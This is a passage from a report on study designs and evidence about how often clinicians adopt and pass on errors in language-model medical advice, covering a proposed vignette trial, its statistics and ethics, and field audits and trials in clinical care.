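Each clinician would end by writing a note for a colleague. A second clinician, not told about the AI, would make a diagnosis from the note and the patient's test results. Some would get a note from a clinician who had read the model's wrong advice, and others would get a note on the same patient from a clinician who had worked alone. Graders who did not know which group each note came from would search all the notes for the model's false statements, including false details attached to a correct diagnosis.

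| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice and no advice | Transferred errors |
| Correct AI advice and no advice | Mistakes that the model prevents |
| Wrong advice under the two labels | Whether clinicians follow an AI more readily than a colleague |
| Clinicians who answered first and those who did not | The effect of committing to an answer |
| Second clinicians who read the two kinds of note | Errors passed on to a colleague |

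Sorin and Klang have called for studies that follow errors beyond the signed note. Following the same errors through every step matters because multiplying acceptance rates from separate studies can underestimate how many errors persist. Suppose one study finds that clinicians accept 40% of a model's errors, and another finds that their colleagues accept 40% of the errors in notes. Multiplying the rates gives 16% accepted at both steps. But suppose half of the errors are obvious, with a 10% chance of acceptance at each step, and half are plausible, with a 70% chance. Each study would still find an average of 40% if it started with this mixture, but 1% of the obvious errors and 49% of the plausible ones would be accepted at both steps, an average of 25%. The figure is higher because the first clinician rejects most of the obvious errors, so the second sees mainly plausible ones.

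To detect a fall in acceptance from 40% to 25% when clinicians answer first, such a study would need 38 clinicians in each half of the group with wrong AI advice. Four groups of that size would require 304 clinicians, about seven times as many as in Qazi's trial, plus the second readers. Even then, the study could easily miss a difference of less than about 11 points between the AI and human labels.

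The participants would also have to consent without learning which advice was wrong. The consent form could say that the advice might contain errors, as chatbot warnings do. This might make participants more careful, but hiding the possibility of errors would be a greater deception. Before the first and second clinicians returned to their patients, the researchers would have to point out to them every false statement they had read. Otherwise a doctor might remember an invented dose and prescribe it.

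### Studies with real patients

Researchers cannot plant errors in the advice that guides a real patient's care, because they would be knowingly raising the chance of a wrong treatment with no benefit to that patient. They could not rely on the doctor to catch the errors, because the purpose of the study would be to find out how often doctors miss them.

Field studies therefore have to wait for errors the model makes on its own, and researchers usually identify these after the visit. If researchers read the advice during the visit and saw a dangerous mistake, they would have to intervene, and would not learn whether the doctor would have caught it.

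Few field studies exist. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

The audit by Agweyu and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often clinicians accept harmful advice in real care. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for advice. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits and judged that the clinician had fully adopted the advice in 25 of these, partly adopted it in 42 and not acted on it in 48. The rate of full or partial adoption was 58% (95% confidence interval roughly 49 to 67%). Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

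The physicians attributed a change to the model only if it matched something specific in the model's reply and departed from the clinician's first note. But the clinician may have had the same idea before reading the reply and not yet written it down. The researchers also re-examined the 37 most serious harmful recommendations. Many were matters of judgement, and in some the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician who kept that plan might have done so without the model.

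This also weakens the comparison in Agweyu and colleagues' audit, which reports that clinicians took up 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of helpful advice. The 22% appears to be the 118 visits in which the model's advice reduced a risk, out of 547 whose first notes had raised a safety concern. Clinicians had to change the plan to count as taking up helpful advice, but they could count as taking up harmful advice by keeping a bad plan. Clinicians who mostly ignored the model could therefore produce some of the same difference.

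Their later trial had a control group, which the audit lacked. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians, to work with or without the model. They enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Clinicians fully or partly followed the advice in 76.8% of the 1,000 replies that reviewers examined. Because reviewers considered 918 of those replies fully or mostly safe and appropriate, this figure does not measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

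Researchers in the trial had to report serious events to an independent safety board within 48 hours, and they found none that the model had caused. But they estimate that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. A study of whether clinicians adopt a model's errors can be much smaller, because it counts decisions, which are far more common than deaths.

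In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Abaluck and colleagues studied real patients without exposing them to a model's mistakes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers questioned each patient and wrote a care plan, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. The workers did not treat the patient or mention a diagnosis. A physician did a fresh examination, treated the patient, and later graded both plans without knowing which was which. The researchers had registered the comparison of the two plans as their main analysis.

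The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This suggests that they did little to filter out unhelpful advice, even though they had learned in training that the feedback might be flawed. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, though, so a recommendation that departs from it is not necessarily wrong.

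The Nigerian study did not test whether the model's errors reached a second clinician, because the physician treated the patient before reading the health worker's plans. Researchers could extend it by giving those plans to another clinician not involved in the patient's care and asking for a diagnosis. If some of the model's feedback were hidden at random, this would measure how often its natural errors pass from one clinician to another. The patient's treatment would still depend only on the physician who had examined them.
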